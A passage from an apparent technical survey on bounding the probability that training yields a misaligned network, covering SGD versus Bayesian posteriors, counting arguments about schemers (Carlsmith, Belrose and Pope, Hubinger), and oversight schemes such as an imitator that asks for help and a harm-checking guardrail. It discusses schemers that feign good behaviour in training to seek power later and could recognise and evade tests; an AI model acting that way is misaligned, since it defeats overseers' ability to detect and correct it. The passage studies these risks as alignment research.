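Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis without a Gaussian process. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network got every training example right. This method, called Guess and Check, picks solutions with probability proportional to their volume. It is practical only for tiny data sets, because even getting 32 yes-or-no labels right by flipping coins takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average. On such data sets, the networks it found were about as accurate on new examples as those trained with SGD.

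Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the match depended on a poor choice of initial weights for SGD. They trained networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights drawn from the same range as in the original study, SGD reached a test accuracy of 83.6% and Guess and Check 82.8%. These weights were large and produced very large output scores. If the right label's score is ahead by m, the gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.27 for m = 1 but about two billionths for m = 20. SGD therefore practically stopped once it had fitted the images. With standard initial weights, its accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and Check didn't improve, because rescaling a layer doesn't change which label has the higher score.

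Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These already fitted every training image, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. SGD's networks were also more accurate than Guess and Check's when the two had similar loss, adjusted for the scale of the weights. This comparison controls for the fact that SGD keeps lowering the loss after it has fitted the labels, while Guess and Check does not use the loss.

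They then varied the size of the networks to separate the optimiser's bias from the architecture's. Making networks wider improved SGD's results but hardly affected Guess and Check, so the benefit came from SGD. Making them deeper tended to hurt both methods, so the architecture caused the harm, at least with so few examples. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), Guess and Check works because random weights usually produce simple functions, and it fails with an architecture designed to lack that preference.

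Results on larger data sets were more favourable to the volume hypothesis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used methods from molecular physics to estimate the volume at each level of training loss and test performance. They studied four tasks and networks with up to a million weights. At low training loss, the networks with the most volume did at least as well as those trained with SGD, although the advantage faded in very wide networks. That supports the claim that good solutions have most of the volume. But in the cases where the high-volume networks did better than the SGD-trained ones, SGD wasn't sampling in proportion to volume.

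Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They used their method for counting settings of networks with +1 or −1 weights to compare the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data perfectly with the accuracy SGD reached. The table shows the ranges over three architectures, each tested on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | SGD's lead |
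|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5–33.4% | 46.2–59.0% | 16.7–27.4 points |
| 300 | 61.5–70.5% | 67.6–83.6% | 6.1–14.9 points |
| 600 | 65.6–77.1% | 72.4–87.3% | 6.7–11.7 points |

SGD's lead generally shrank as the data grew, which fits both earlier results. However, the lead in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, and the ratio of their errors didn't always shrink. For the smallest network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors on the full training set as gradient descent did with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The estimated volume also falls steeply on either side of the most common accuracy, and more steeply with more data. Networks as accurate as SGD's may therefore make up a very small share of the volume even at 600 images.

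There is also a theoretical reason to expect good solutions to have most of the volume. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) studied ReLU networks of width W and depth D when a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data. The small network fits inside the large one in a huge number of ways, since most of the extra weights are free as long as the extra units hardly affect the original ones. They proved that a random network that fits the data has an error of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and constants. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million weights. A version of the theorem allows some wrong labels in the data. But the theorem covers only random sampling, and whether it extends to SGD remains open.

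None of these tests involved a modern language model. The networks had at most a few tens of millions of weights and usually learned to sort inputs into two or ten classes. Language models also rarely predict every training token correctly, so a test would have to compare them with a Gibbs posterior instead of a random draw from the perfect solutions.

### From the posterior to SGD

Suppose somebody proves that misaligned functions have a total probability of 10^−6 under the posterior P. Suppose also that SGD's distribution Q is very close to P, with KL(Q‖P) equal to 1 nat. One nat would hardly change a PAC-Bayes bound on average error, but it can greatly change the probability of a misaligned function.

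Let q be the probability that SGD finds a misaligned function. Sorting functions into two groups, misaligned and other, can't increase the KL divergence between Q and P. Therefore

q · ln(q/10^−6) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − 10^−6)) ≤ 1.

The largest q that satisfies this is about 0.095, so SGD could produce a misaligned network in 9.5% of runs, 95,000 times as often as sampling from the posterior would. The bound is tight, because multiplying the probability of every misaligned function by about 95,000 and that of every other function by about 0.905 gives a distribution exactly 1 nat from the posterior.

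Reducing p, the posterior probability of misaligned functions, helps little because the limit on q, the probability that SGD finds one, falls only about as fast as 1/ln(1/p). The limit is 4.3% when p is 10^−12 and 0.45% when p is 10^−100. To guarantee that SGD finds misaligned functions at most ten times as often as the posterior does at p = 10^−6, the KL divergence would have to be below 0.000014 nats. In the main experiment by Mingard and colleagues, the functions outside the shared group of 913 imply a divergence of at least 0.07 nats.

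The same problem affects Maurer's guarantee for a single network drawn from the Gibbs posterior. If that guarantee fails with probability 1%, it could fail with probability 36% for a network drawn from a distribution 1 nat away.

A uniform limit on the ratio of the two distributions would solve the problem. If SGD finds each function at most K times as often as the posterior does, then

Q(misaligned) ≤ K · P(misaligned),

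so K = 100 would turn 10^−6 into at most 10^−4. A limit on the average of (Q/P)² under the posterior would also help. If that average is at most M, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

Q(misaligned) ≤ √(M · P(misaligned)).

With M = 2 and a posterior probability of 10^−6, the limit is 0.14%.

Nobody seems to have proved such a limit for SGD on realistic networks. A proof would have to bound Scherlis and Belrose's density ratio, and they offer only a hypothesis about its size. For individual settings of the weights, a uniform limit is impossible in general. In the two-weight example, gradient descent without noise keeps concentrating its distribution along y, so the ratio of its density at the centre to the posterior's grows without bound. A limit could still hold for whole functions, because each function includes many settings.

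The ratio is exactly 1 for some weights, such as those attached to pixels that are blank in every training image. Their gradient is zero, so plain SGD leaves them at their random initial values, and their posterior distribution is the same as their initial one. Weights that affect both the training outputs and the behaviour on unfamiliar inputs are harder to deal with, because SGD's bias towards certain training outputs can also bias that behaviour.

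Experiments can't easily replace a proof. Showing with 99% confidence that SGD finds misaligned functions less than once in a million runs would take about 4.6 million complete training runs with no misaligned result, plus a reliable way to recognise misaligned functions. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the volume of the starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, which is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces it. This would avoid the posterior, but someone would have to specify the behaviour first. Existing estimators for basin volume also usually come out too low, and an estimator with that bias couldn't show that the probability is small.

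## Can the probability of a misaligned network be bounded without describing misaligned networks?

The prior and the training data alone can't usefully bound the probability of a misaligned network. Even if SGD sampled exactly from the Bayesian posterior, we would still need some information about which functions are misaligned. This information can be much less than a full list, but nobody has yet found a substitute that works for the failures AI safety researchers worry about most.

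### Eight requests

Suppose a system can receive eight requests and must approve or refuse each one, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions from requests to answers. Training teaches it the right answers to requests 1 to 6. Random weights get all six right with probability 10%. Four functions get all six right, and they differ only in their answers to requests 7 and 8. Either answer to request 7 is acceptable, but approving request 8 would do serious harm.

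| Function | Request 7 | Request 8 | Prior volume | Posterior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Approves | Refuses | 6% | 60% |
| f₂ | Approves | Approves | 3% | 30% |
| f₃ | Refuses | Refuses | 0.8% | 8% |
| f₄ | Refuses | Approves | 0.2% | 2% |

Each posterior share is the function's prior volume divided by the total of 10%. Since f₂ and f₄ approve request 8, the misaligned share is 30% + 2% = 32%.

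The training data had no effect on the balance between f₁ and f₂. By Bayes' rule, their posterior odds are their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods, which are the probabilities they give to the observed answers:

Q(f₂)/Q(f₁) = (3%/6%) · (1/1) = 1/2.

Both functions get all six training answers right, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the developers decided that approving request 7 was correct and trained on that too, that would rule out f₃ and f₄ and raise the misaligned share slightly, from 32% to 33% (30/90). Only training on request 8 would rule out f₂.

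A PAC-Bayes bound can't distinguish f₁ from f₂ either, because it depends only on the total volume of the consistent functions. If f₁ and f₂ swapped prior volumes, the misaligned share would be 62% instead of 32%, but the bound would stay the same.

To get the 32% figure, we had to know which functions approve request 8 and that approving it is harmful. A better calculation would have needed this information too. Suppose a formula used only the prior and the training data to give an upper limit on the misaligned share, and the limit was valid for any definition of "misaligned". One possible definition counts all four consistent functions as misaligned, which makes the share 100%. The formula would therefore have to give 100% for every definition, since the definition isn't one of its inputs.

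### Describing the bad functions

The most direct solution is to say what misaligned functions do. A rule such as "approves request 8" picks out f₂ and f₄ without listing them. For small classifiers, the Gaussian process that Valle Pérez and colleagues used can estimate the probability. One estimates how often random weights both fit the training labels and give the unwanted answer to a chosen input, then divides that by how often they fit the training labels.

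Such a calculation covers only the inputs and answers somebody has specified, so it would miss a network that approved a dangerous ninth request nobody had thought of. For large networks, basin-volume estimates tend to be too low, which is a further obstacle.

Some kinds of misalignment are hard to describe as answers to particular inputs. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) studies the possibility that a model might do well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer. A schemer has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens beyond the period over which training rewards it, and seek reward as a means to power. These conditions concern the reasons for a model's behaviour, so a schemer and an honest model could give the same answers to every question a developer is able to ask.

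The probability also depends on how bad a network has to be to count as misaligned. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that on common definitions, a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned. Nearly every network might be misaligned in this sense without doing any damage. Arguments about catastrophe need a stronger definition, and Thorstad suggests two. A misaligned system could be one that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or one that values some other goal so much that achieving it would outweigh that harm. A bound on the probability that a network meets one of these definitions implies little about the others, unless every network that meets one also meets another.

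### Describing the good functions

A developer could instead describe acceptable behaviour and treat everything else as misaligned, including failures nobody has imagined. If good functions have at least a share g of the posterior, misaligned ones have at most 1 − g. This limit still holds if the developer overlooks a good function, but it is looser. In the example, recognising only f₁ as good gives a limit of 40%, and also recognising f₃ gives the exact answer of 32%.

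Unfortunately it requires very precise volume estimates. To show that good functions make up at least 99% of the volume of consistent functions, one needs a lower limit on the good volume and an upper limit on the total, and the logarithms of these two limits can differ by at most ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats. For the 10,000 MNIST images that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, the logarithm of the total volume was about −1,428, so the 10% disagreement between their two estimation methods would amount to about 143 nats. (Guarantees that rest only on the prior weight of the correct function avoid this comparison, but they need other assumptions.)

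Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the related question of how hard it is to describe what is good. In their model, a designer has preferences between outcomes and sends a message about them, such as a set of choices between pairs of outcomes. An agent constructs an approximate objective from the message and pursues it with full knowledge of its environment. The message must have at least as many bits as the mutual information between the true preferences and the approximate objective, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies a prohibitively large amount of information.

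The amount of information a designer needs depends on the prior. A message of k bits can multiply the chance of hitting an unknown target by at most 2^k. If an objective chosen without any information would be safe with probability 2^−100, the designer needs at least 99 bits to raise that probability to one half. A hundred yes-or-no choices could in principle provide them. The requirement becomes too hard to meet only if the initial probability is far smaller, or if the designer's choices carry very little information about the cases that matter. Whether either is true of real AI systems depends on whether the theorem's conditions describe them.

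### Testing a sample of networks

Another option is to train m networks from different random starts and test them all. The calculation is the same as for testing one network on many inputs. If the test catches every misaligned network and finds none, then the share p of misaligned networks satisfies, with 95% confidence,

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

A hundred clean networks give a limit of about 3%, and a thousand give about 0.3%. The formula doesn't use the prior, the posterior or the number of weights. It also applies to networks trained with SGD, so it doesn't matter whether SGD samples in proportion to volume. Carlsmith suspects that SGD's path through the space of possible models affects which one it finds, but a sample of trained networks already includes any such effect.

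The networks in the sample have to come from separate training runs, because we may learn little about one network by testing another. Carlsmith mentions an experiment by McCoy and colleagues, who trained several versions of the language model BERT on the same data and found that they sometimes generalised very differently. With a single network, the formula gives a limit of 95%, and this method can't give a lower one for a model so expensive that its developer trains it only once.

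A more basic limitation is that the test has to elicit the misbehaviour. In the eight-request example, a sample of eight networks would include a misaligned one with about 95% probability, because the probability that all eight are aligned is 0.68^8, or about 4.6%. But a tester who never tries request 8 can't distinguish f₂ from f₁, however many networks the sample contains.

Suppose a test catches a misaligned network with probability t. Then m clean results show only that p · t is below about 3/m, so

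p ≤ 3/(m · t).

For 300 networks, the upper limit on the probability of misalignment is 1% if t, the chance that the test catches a misaligned network, is 100%. The limit rises to 10% if t is 10%, and is useless if t is 1%. A developer can estimate t by deliberately training misaligned networks and running the test on them. But the estimate applies only to networks that resemble those, so it again depends on knowing what misaligned networks are like. If scheming networks recognise the test, t could be close to zero.

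### Arguing that bad functions are complex

The remaining approach is to use the prior's bias toward simple functions, which Valle Pérez and colleagues observed in their small network. Suppose that a function whose shortest description has K bits has a prior volume of about 2^−K. If misaligned functions need at least 1,000 bits, each one individually has a volume of at most about 10^−301.

The trouble is that there can be about 2^K functions of complexity K. Adding up their volumes gives

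2^K · 2^−K = 1,

so the limit for each level of complexity is 100%. Requiring every description to mark its own end keeps the total over all levels below 1, but not necessarily far below. A useful limit would have to show that misaligned functions make up only a small part of the functions at each level. If they made up one in a million, for example, their volume would be at most one millionth. But showing that requires information about the misaligned functions, and the argument from complexity was meant to do without it.

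Misaligned functions are easier to analyse if they match the good function except under some special condition, when they do something harmful. If describing the good function takes K bits, indicating that there is an exception takes another c bits, and specifying the condition and the harmful behaviour takes L more, such a function has a volume of about 2^−(K + c + L).

A more elaborate condition makes L larger and each individual function rarer, but elaborate conditions outnumber simple ones, and these two effects can cancel. If the descriptions are self-delimiting, the values of 2^−L for all possible exceptions sum to at most 1. The whole family therefore has volume at most 2^−(K + c), which is 2^−c times the volume of the good function. With c = 10, the ratio is 1/1,024.

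This limit covers even conditions that nobody has thought of, but it depends entirely on c, which depends on the language of the descriptions. If another language used three bits to mark an exception, the ratio would be 1/8. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about which notion of simplicity they mean. Theorists usually ignore the choice of language because it changes the length of any description by at most a constant, but here the limit depends on that constant. To apply the limit to a neural network, we would need to know how much encoding an exception in its weights reduces the prior volume.

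The limit also doesn't cover functions that pursue a different goal from the start. These don't contain the good function, so they needn't be more complex than it. In experiments by Soligo and colleagues, broadly harmful models were more efficient than narrowly harmful ones, so worse behaviour may not always require more complexity.

### Counting schemers

The same difficulty lies behind a long dispute about whether AI training is likely to produce schemers. The dispute began with an argument about goals, which Carlsmith sets out. Suppose that training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within a fixed period. On this argument, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well. It could want gold coins in that period, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible,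 because behaving well in training helps it survive to pursue that goal later. In this sense there are "more" schemers that do well in training, so one might expect SGD to find one.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't accept it as it stands. The step from "more" to "more likely" assumes that SGD is equally likely to pick any individual model. Carlsmith also notes that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so it needs a measure, and "count" is only used loosely.

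By analogy, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, that ratio is a poor guide to where he ate.

Carlsmith also shows how selection could overcome a very large ratio. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent at least halved the possibilities, 100 steps could offset that ratio, and large training runs have far more steps.

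But the halving helps only if it removes schemers faster than non-schemers. If both get the same reward, the training data don't favour either, just as they didn't favour f₁ over f₂. The 100 bits would have to come from a difference in reward or a bias in SGD. For example, Carlsmith discusses the possibility that the extra computation scheming requires makes schemers slightly worse at the task.

Carlsmith finds a weaker argument persuasive, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids all of them. He describes this argument as unprincipled and informal. It is a reason to investigate schemers, but it doesn't estimate their volume and can't support a particular probability.

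### The overfitting parody

In their reply, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope construct a parallel argument for the false conclusion that we should expect SGD to find a network that overfits. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on inputs outside the training data, so there are "more" networks that overfit. They quantify this by counting possible addition tables. Yet networks do learn to add, and larger networks, which can represent more overfitting functions, usually generalise better than smaller ones.

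Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every outcome equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, applying it to every orientation of a die in space would imply that dice often come to rest on their corners.

Bertrand's paradox, which they mention as another example, concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it perpendicular to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

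The parody is a good argument against weighting all functions equally, but it is much weaker evidence about how common schemers are, because a schemer doesn't overfit. It answers fresh test questions correctly as long as that is useful to it. Good test performance shows that functions with many test errors have little weight, but it doesn't change the odds between an honest function and a scheming one that agree on both the training and test data.

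Belrose and Pope nevertheless put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. To reach that figure, they have to make claims about schemers in particular. They argue that neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which should make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement.

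These arguments that schemers have low prior volume are informal and rely on a description of what schemers do. They could be right, but Belrose and Pope don't derive 0.1% from them. The point about shallow networks is also weaker for models that reason step by step in writing before they answer, since that reasoning can take many more steps than the network has layers.

Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals. Counting makes more sense if a model has something like a slot that holds its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. They doubt that training would produce this design, because an engine that can pursue any goal has to keep a lot of information that is useless for the current one. They think a model learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and that a goal is just a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. If they are right, a list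 of possible goals is little help in estimating the volume of the networks that have them.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith replied in the comments that the parody doesn't settle what to believe about schemers. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, along with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Bob went golfing last week, although there were many more cinemas. Carlsmith doubts that learning this should greatly reduce our confidence that Bob ate at a Chinese restaurant on Saturday.

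Suppose we begin with even odds between two theories. In the first, Bob picks a venue at random, so larger categories are more likely. In the second, he is equally likely to choose any category. Golf had a probability of 9% under the first theory and 33% under the second, so learning that he played golf lowers the probability of the first theory from 50% to 21%. The probability of a Chinese restaurant then falls from 62% to 46%, a moderate change that supports Carlsmith's point.

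The evidence from neural networks is far stronger, however. If SGD picked functions uniformly, it would be practically impossible for a network to learn addition, so seeing one network do so rules out that theory. In the restaurant example, ruling out random choice among venues would leave Chinese food with a probability of one third. Similarly, the evidence against uniform counting removes the advantage schemers got from being numerous, but doesn't give honest models an advantage.

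Carlsmith then asks which functions SGD is biased towards. If SGD avoids overfitting because it favours functions with some property that schemers lack, that would be good evidence against scheming. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but some people argue that schemers have an advantage in simplicity, because almost any simple long-term goal will do for them. Carlsmith considers this weak evidence, partly because the extra reasoning that scheming requires seems a larger disadvantage. He agrees that direct evidence about SGD's biases would be more valuable than any counting argument.

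### Functions, weights and programs

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, raised a different objection in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He wrote that Belrose and Pope were counting functions, but that a proper counting argument has to count settings of the weights, or the algorithms that compute the functions.

Hubinger illustrated this with data points that lie on a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while countless others pass through the same points and deviate elsewhere. But many programs compute the line, since a short program for it can be padded with comments or other irrelevant material. Suppose that every program has exactly 20,000 bits, and that specifying the line takes 50 of them while memorising the points one at a time takes 10,000. The remaining bits can be anything, so 2^19,950 programs compute the line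 and 2^10,000 memorise the points, a ratio of 2^9,950 to 1.

This is the idea of prior volume applied to programs instead of weights. It correctly predicts that networks will generalise, so the overfitting parody doesn't refute it. But it doesn't settle whether schemers or honest models have more volume. Hubinger conceded that nobody understands the space of network weights well enough to make that comparison effectively. Belrose answered that the claim that more weight settings correspond to schemers is empirical and could easily turn out to be false.

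Critics also quoted an earlier talk in which Hubinger compared kinds of models by number. He said there was essentially one way for a model to have exactly the intended values built in, and more ways for a model to get those values by pointing to an outside source. One critic objected that more than one weight setting must work, because rescaling alone gives infinitely many settings for the same function. Hubinger replied that the talk was a high-level explanation. The objection matters for probabilities because a single function can have more volume than all the alternatives combined, as f₁ does in the eight-request example.

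Belrose suggested the Gaussian process as a more realistic way to count. Hubinger welcomed the idea but warned that it is hard to connect such low-level mathematics to something like deception. To use the Gaussian process, somebody would have to choose inputs on which schemers and honest models behave differently and say which outputs a schemer would give, and neither side had done this.

### Goals or behaviour?

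In a later comment on the same essay, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A program that contains the words "The goal is" and then reads the random bits that follow has a shorter specification than "The goal is helpfulness", and nearly all possible random bits give some other goal. At eight bits per letter, random bits would spell "helpfulness" about once in 2^88 attempts.

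If a network's goals worked like this, helpful goals would have very little volume. But this conclusion assumes that networks have a separate slot for goals, which Belrose and Pope doubt. It also assumes that the system is capable enough to see that good behaviour in training would serve whatever random goal it had. Byrnes makes this second assumption openly, because the argument concerns very powerful AI. Byrnes also agrees that counting would provide negligible evidence if such scheming weren't a realistic possibility. The 2^88 is therefore a ratio within a particular model of how minds work, and nobody has yet connected that model to the weights of a trained network.

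The disagreement continued in an online discussion in May 2026. One participant used Bertrand's paradox to argue that claims about "most" goals have no definite meaning until one says how a goal is chosen. Another answered that friendly goals are a tiny share of almost any space of goals, unless one deliberately builds in information that favours them. The first replied that this merely counts spaces of goals instead of goals. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, but natural selection produced legs many times.

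Thorstad finds a similar gap in arguments that AI systems will seek power. Power would help an agent achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that many agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money helps people achieve most of their goals, yet few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved theorems in which, in a certain sense, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. These theorems are about reward functions, so we would need a further argument to say what share of trained networks would behave that way.

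Thorstad also offers evidence for optimism. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research on a cure for cancer, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This weakens the idea that an AI would follow a badly worded instruction literally because it understood nothing else. It is little evidence about schemers, which would give the same answer. Thorstad also expects broader training to leave less room for harmful generalisation. That is plausible for mistakes that resemble the training examples, but in the eight-request example, training on request 7 did not remove f₂.

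The model by Marklund and colleagues shows that the estimated danger depends heavily on whether one measures behaviour or goals. A robot controlled by a network with random weights would probably just fall over, so nearly all of the prior volume belongs to harmless networks. A superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly chosen objective would probably cause a catastrophe, so nearly all objectives are dangerous under that measure. Training begins with random networks and selects for skill, so the relevant probability is the share of dangerous networks among the skilled ones that fit the training data. Calculating that share from either measure requires an account of how training connects a network's weights to the goals it pursues.

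## Which guarantees need only the prior weight of the correct function?

Some guarantees require only that the correct hypothesis has enough prior weight, regardless of how many misaligned hypotheses there are or what they would do. The simplest limits the total error of a learner that averages over all its hypotheses. Stronger ones limit harmful actions by making the learner ask for help, or refuse to act, whenever plausible hypotheses disagree. Nobody can yet apply the stronger ones to a large neural network, because they require a posterior that takes too much computation and a prior weight that nobody knows.

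### A limit on total error

A hypothesis here is anything that gives probabilities to what happens next, such as a network, a program or a model of a person. A Bayesian mixture averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Let w(h) be the prior weight of hypothesis h, and h(x) the probability it gives to a whole sequence of outcomes x. The mixture gives that sequence the probability

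M(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x) ≥ w · h\*(x),

where h\* is the correct hypothesis and w is its prior weight. The inequality holds because all the other terms in the sum are zero or positive. Taking logarithms gives

ln(1/M(x)) ≤ ln(1/h\*(x)) + ln(1/w).

The mixture's total log loss is the sum of −ln of the probability it gave to each outcome. Over any number of predictions, this total is at most ln(1/w) more than the correct hypothesis's, where w is the prior weight of the correct hypothesis.

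If the correct hypothesis has a 1,000-bit description and w is 2^−1,000, the limit is 693 nats. That is also the KL divergence in the earlier PAC-Bayes example, but here the data needn't be independent or come from a fixed distribution. Suppose the correct hypothesis predicts every outcome with certainty. Each time the mixture gives the right outcome a probability of one half or less, its loss grows by at least 0.69 nats, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, whether the mixture makes 60,000 predictions or 60 billion.

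The inequality holds with any hypothesis in place of h\*, correct or not, so the mixture does nearly as well as the best hypothesis that has a reasonable prior weight.

But the bound applies to the mixture, and a trained network is more like a single hypothesis. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses. One is correct, and the others each make one mistake, all at different times. The mixture's total loss is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A learner that follows one leading hypothesis at a time could make 999 mistakes, if it is following each wrong hypothesis when that hypothesis fails. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that error bounds for such learners tend to grow in proportion to 1/w instead of ln(1/w).

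The bound also doesn't determine when the errors occur. In the eight-request example, suppose f₁ is correct, so that w is 6% and the total loss is at most 2.81 nats. The six training requests account for 2.30 nats, which leaves 0.51. If request 8 comes next, the mixture approves it with probability 32%. It therefore gives the right answer a probability of 68%, for a loss of 0.39 nats. This is within the bound, but there is a 32% chance of serious harm. A deceptive hypothesis would make its one false prediction where it does the most damage.

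### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda deal with the timing problem by letting the learner abstain. Their learner imitates a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job, and can ask the demonstrator to choose the next action. Each hypothesis is a model of the demonstrator that gives a probability to every possible action. The environment never restarts, so the learner may have to live with the results of a mistake. At each step, the imitator does the following:

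1. It ranks the models by posterior weight, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose the imitator keeps two models. One goes left with probability 70% and right with 30%, and the other goes left with 20% and right with 80%. The imitator goes left with probability 20%, goes right with 30% and asks with 50%.

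In the eight-request example, an imitator with α = 0.01 would keep all four functions after the six training requests. Since f₁ refuses request 8 and f₂ approves it, the lowest probability that the kept functions assign to each answer is zero, so the imitator always asks. It does this without any information that approving request 8 is harmful, but it also asks about request 7, where either answer would be acceptable.

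As long as the correct model is among those kept, the imitator never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take, however many other models favour it. So α has to be small enough to keep the correct model in the set. The posterior weight of the correct model is w · h\*(x)/M(x), and its reciprocal is

M(x)/(w · h\*(x)) = Σ (w(h)/w) · (h(x)/h\*(x)).

If the data really come from h\*, the average of h(x)/h\*(x) is at most 1 for every h, so the average of the whole sum is at most 1/w. A version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once then shows that the correct model's posterior weight ever falls below δw with probability at most δ. A model with posterior weight of at least α always stays in the set, because the combined weight in step 2 can't exceed 1. With α = δw, the correct model therefore stays in the set forever with probability at least

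1 − α/w.

If w is one in a million, an α of one in a hundred million gives 99%.

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe and useless, so Cohen and colleagues also limit the number of questions. Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step and A the number of possible actions. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A · (24/w + 12)/α³.

The imitator may never stop making queries, but it makes them less and less often. Because α must be smaller than w, the bound is always above 24A/w⁴, which is enormous when w is small. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

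In practice, the imitator can ask far fewer questions than the theorem allows. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't follow the pattern they want. There were 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the agent, and α was 10^−14. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client left. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, and the imitator asked a question on roughly 4% of those steps.

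With equal prior weights for all the models, the theorem limits the sum of θ³ in this experiment to about 2 × 10^50, although the sum over 32,768 steps can't be more than 32,768 anyway. The simulation also shows how cautious the rule is. At step 1,000 of one run, the kept models assigned probabilities from 11% to 44% to a particular recommendation for the second client, and the imitator used the lowest of these, 11%.

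The last theorem concerns whole sequences of events. At a single step, the imitator can take an action itself or get it from the demonstrator by asking, so the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be under the demonstrator alone. Over many steps these factors can compound. For an event that has a very small probability p under the demonstrator over t steps, Cohen and colleagues prove a limit of roughly

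t² · s / (ln(1/p))³,

where s is the limit on the sum of θ³. This covers the cases in which the correct model stays in the set, so one has to add α/w for the others. It also assumes that an action has the same consequences whoever chooses it.

The limit falls very slowly as p shrinks. With the numbers from the travel-agent simulation, p would have to be below about e^(−3 × 10^20) to get a limit of 1%. In practice, the theorem is useful mainly for events that the demonstrator would never cause, because p and the limit are then both zero.

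### Checking actions for harm

A demonstrator isn't always available, and people may want an AI to do things that no demonstrator can. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use similar mathematics for a guardrail, which checks each action an AI proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm may be too high. Here the hypotheses are theories of how the world works, and each assigns a probability of harm to every action in every situation.

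The first result assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. The guardrail selects the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. With enough data, its predicted probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

To prove this, let q\* and H\* be the correct theory's posterior probability and harm estimate, and q and H those of the chosen theory. Since qH ≥ q\*H\*, H is at least H\* · q\*/q, which is at least H\* once the correct theory has the highest posterior. Until then, the guardrail can fail. If the correct theory has a posterior of 10% and predicts harm with probability 50%, while a wrong one has 90% and predicts 10%, the products are 5% and 9%, so the guardrail uses the wrong theory's estimate. The theorem guarantees that this eventually stops, but not how soon.

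This first result also assumes that no two theories make the same predictions about observations. That excludes the case that matters most here, where two theories fit all possible data equally well and differ only on harm.

Their second result drops both this assumption and the one about independence. The guardrail selects a set of theories by the same rule as the imitator and uses the highest harm estimate in the set. If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds this estimate in any situation. Two theories that fit the data equally well may both stay in the set, and the guardrail then uses the more pessimistic one.

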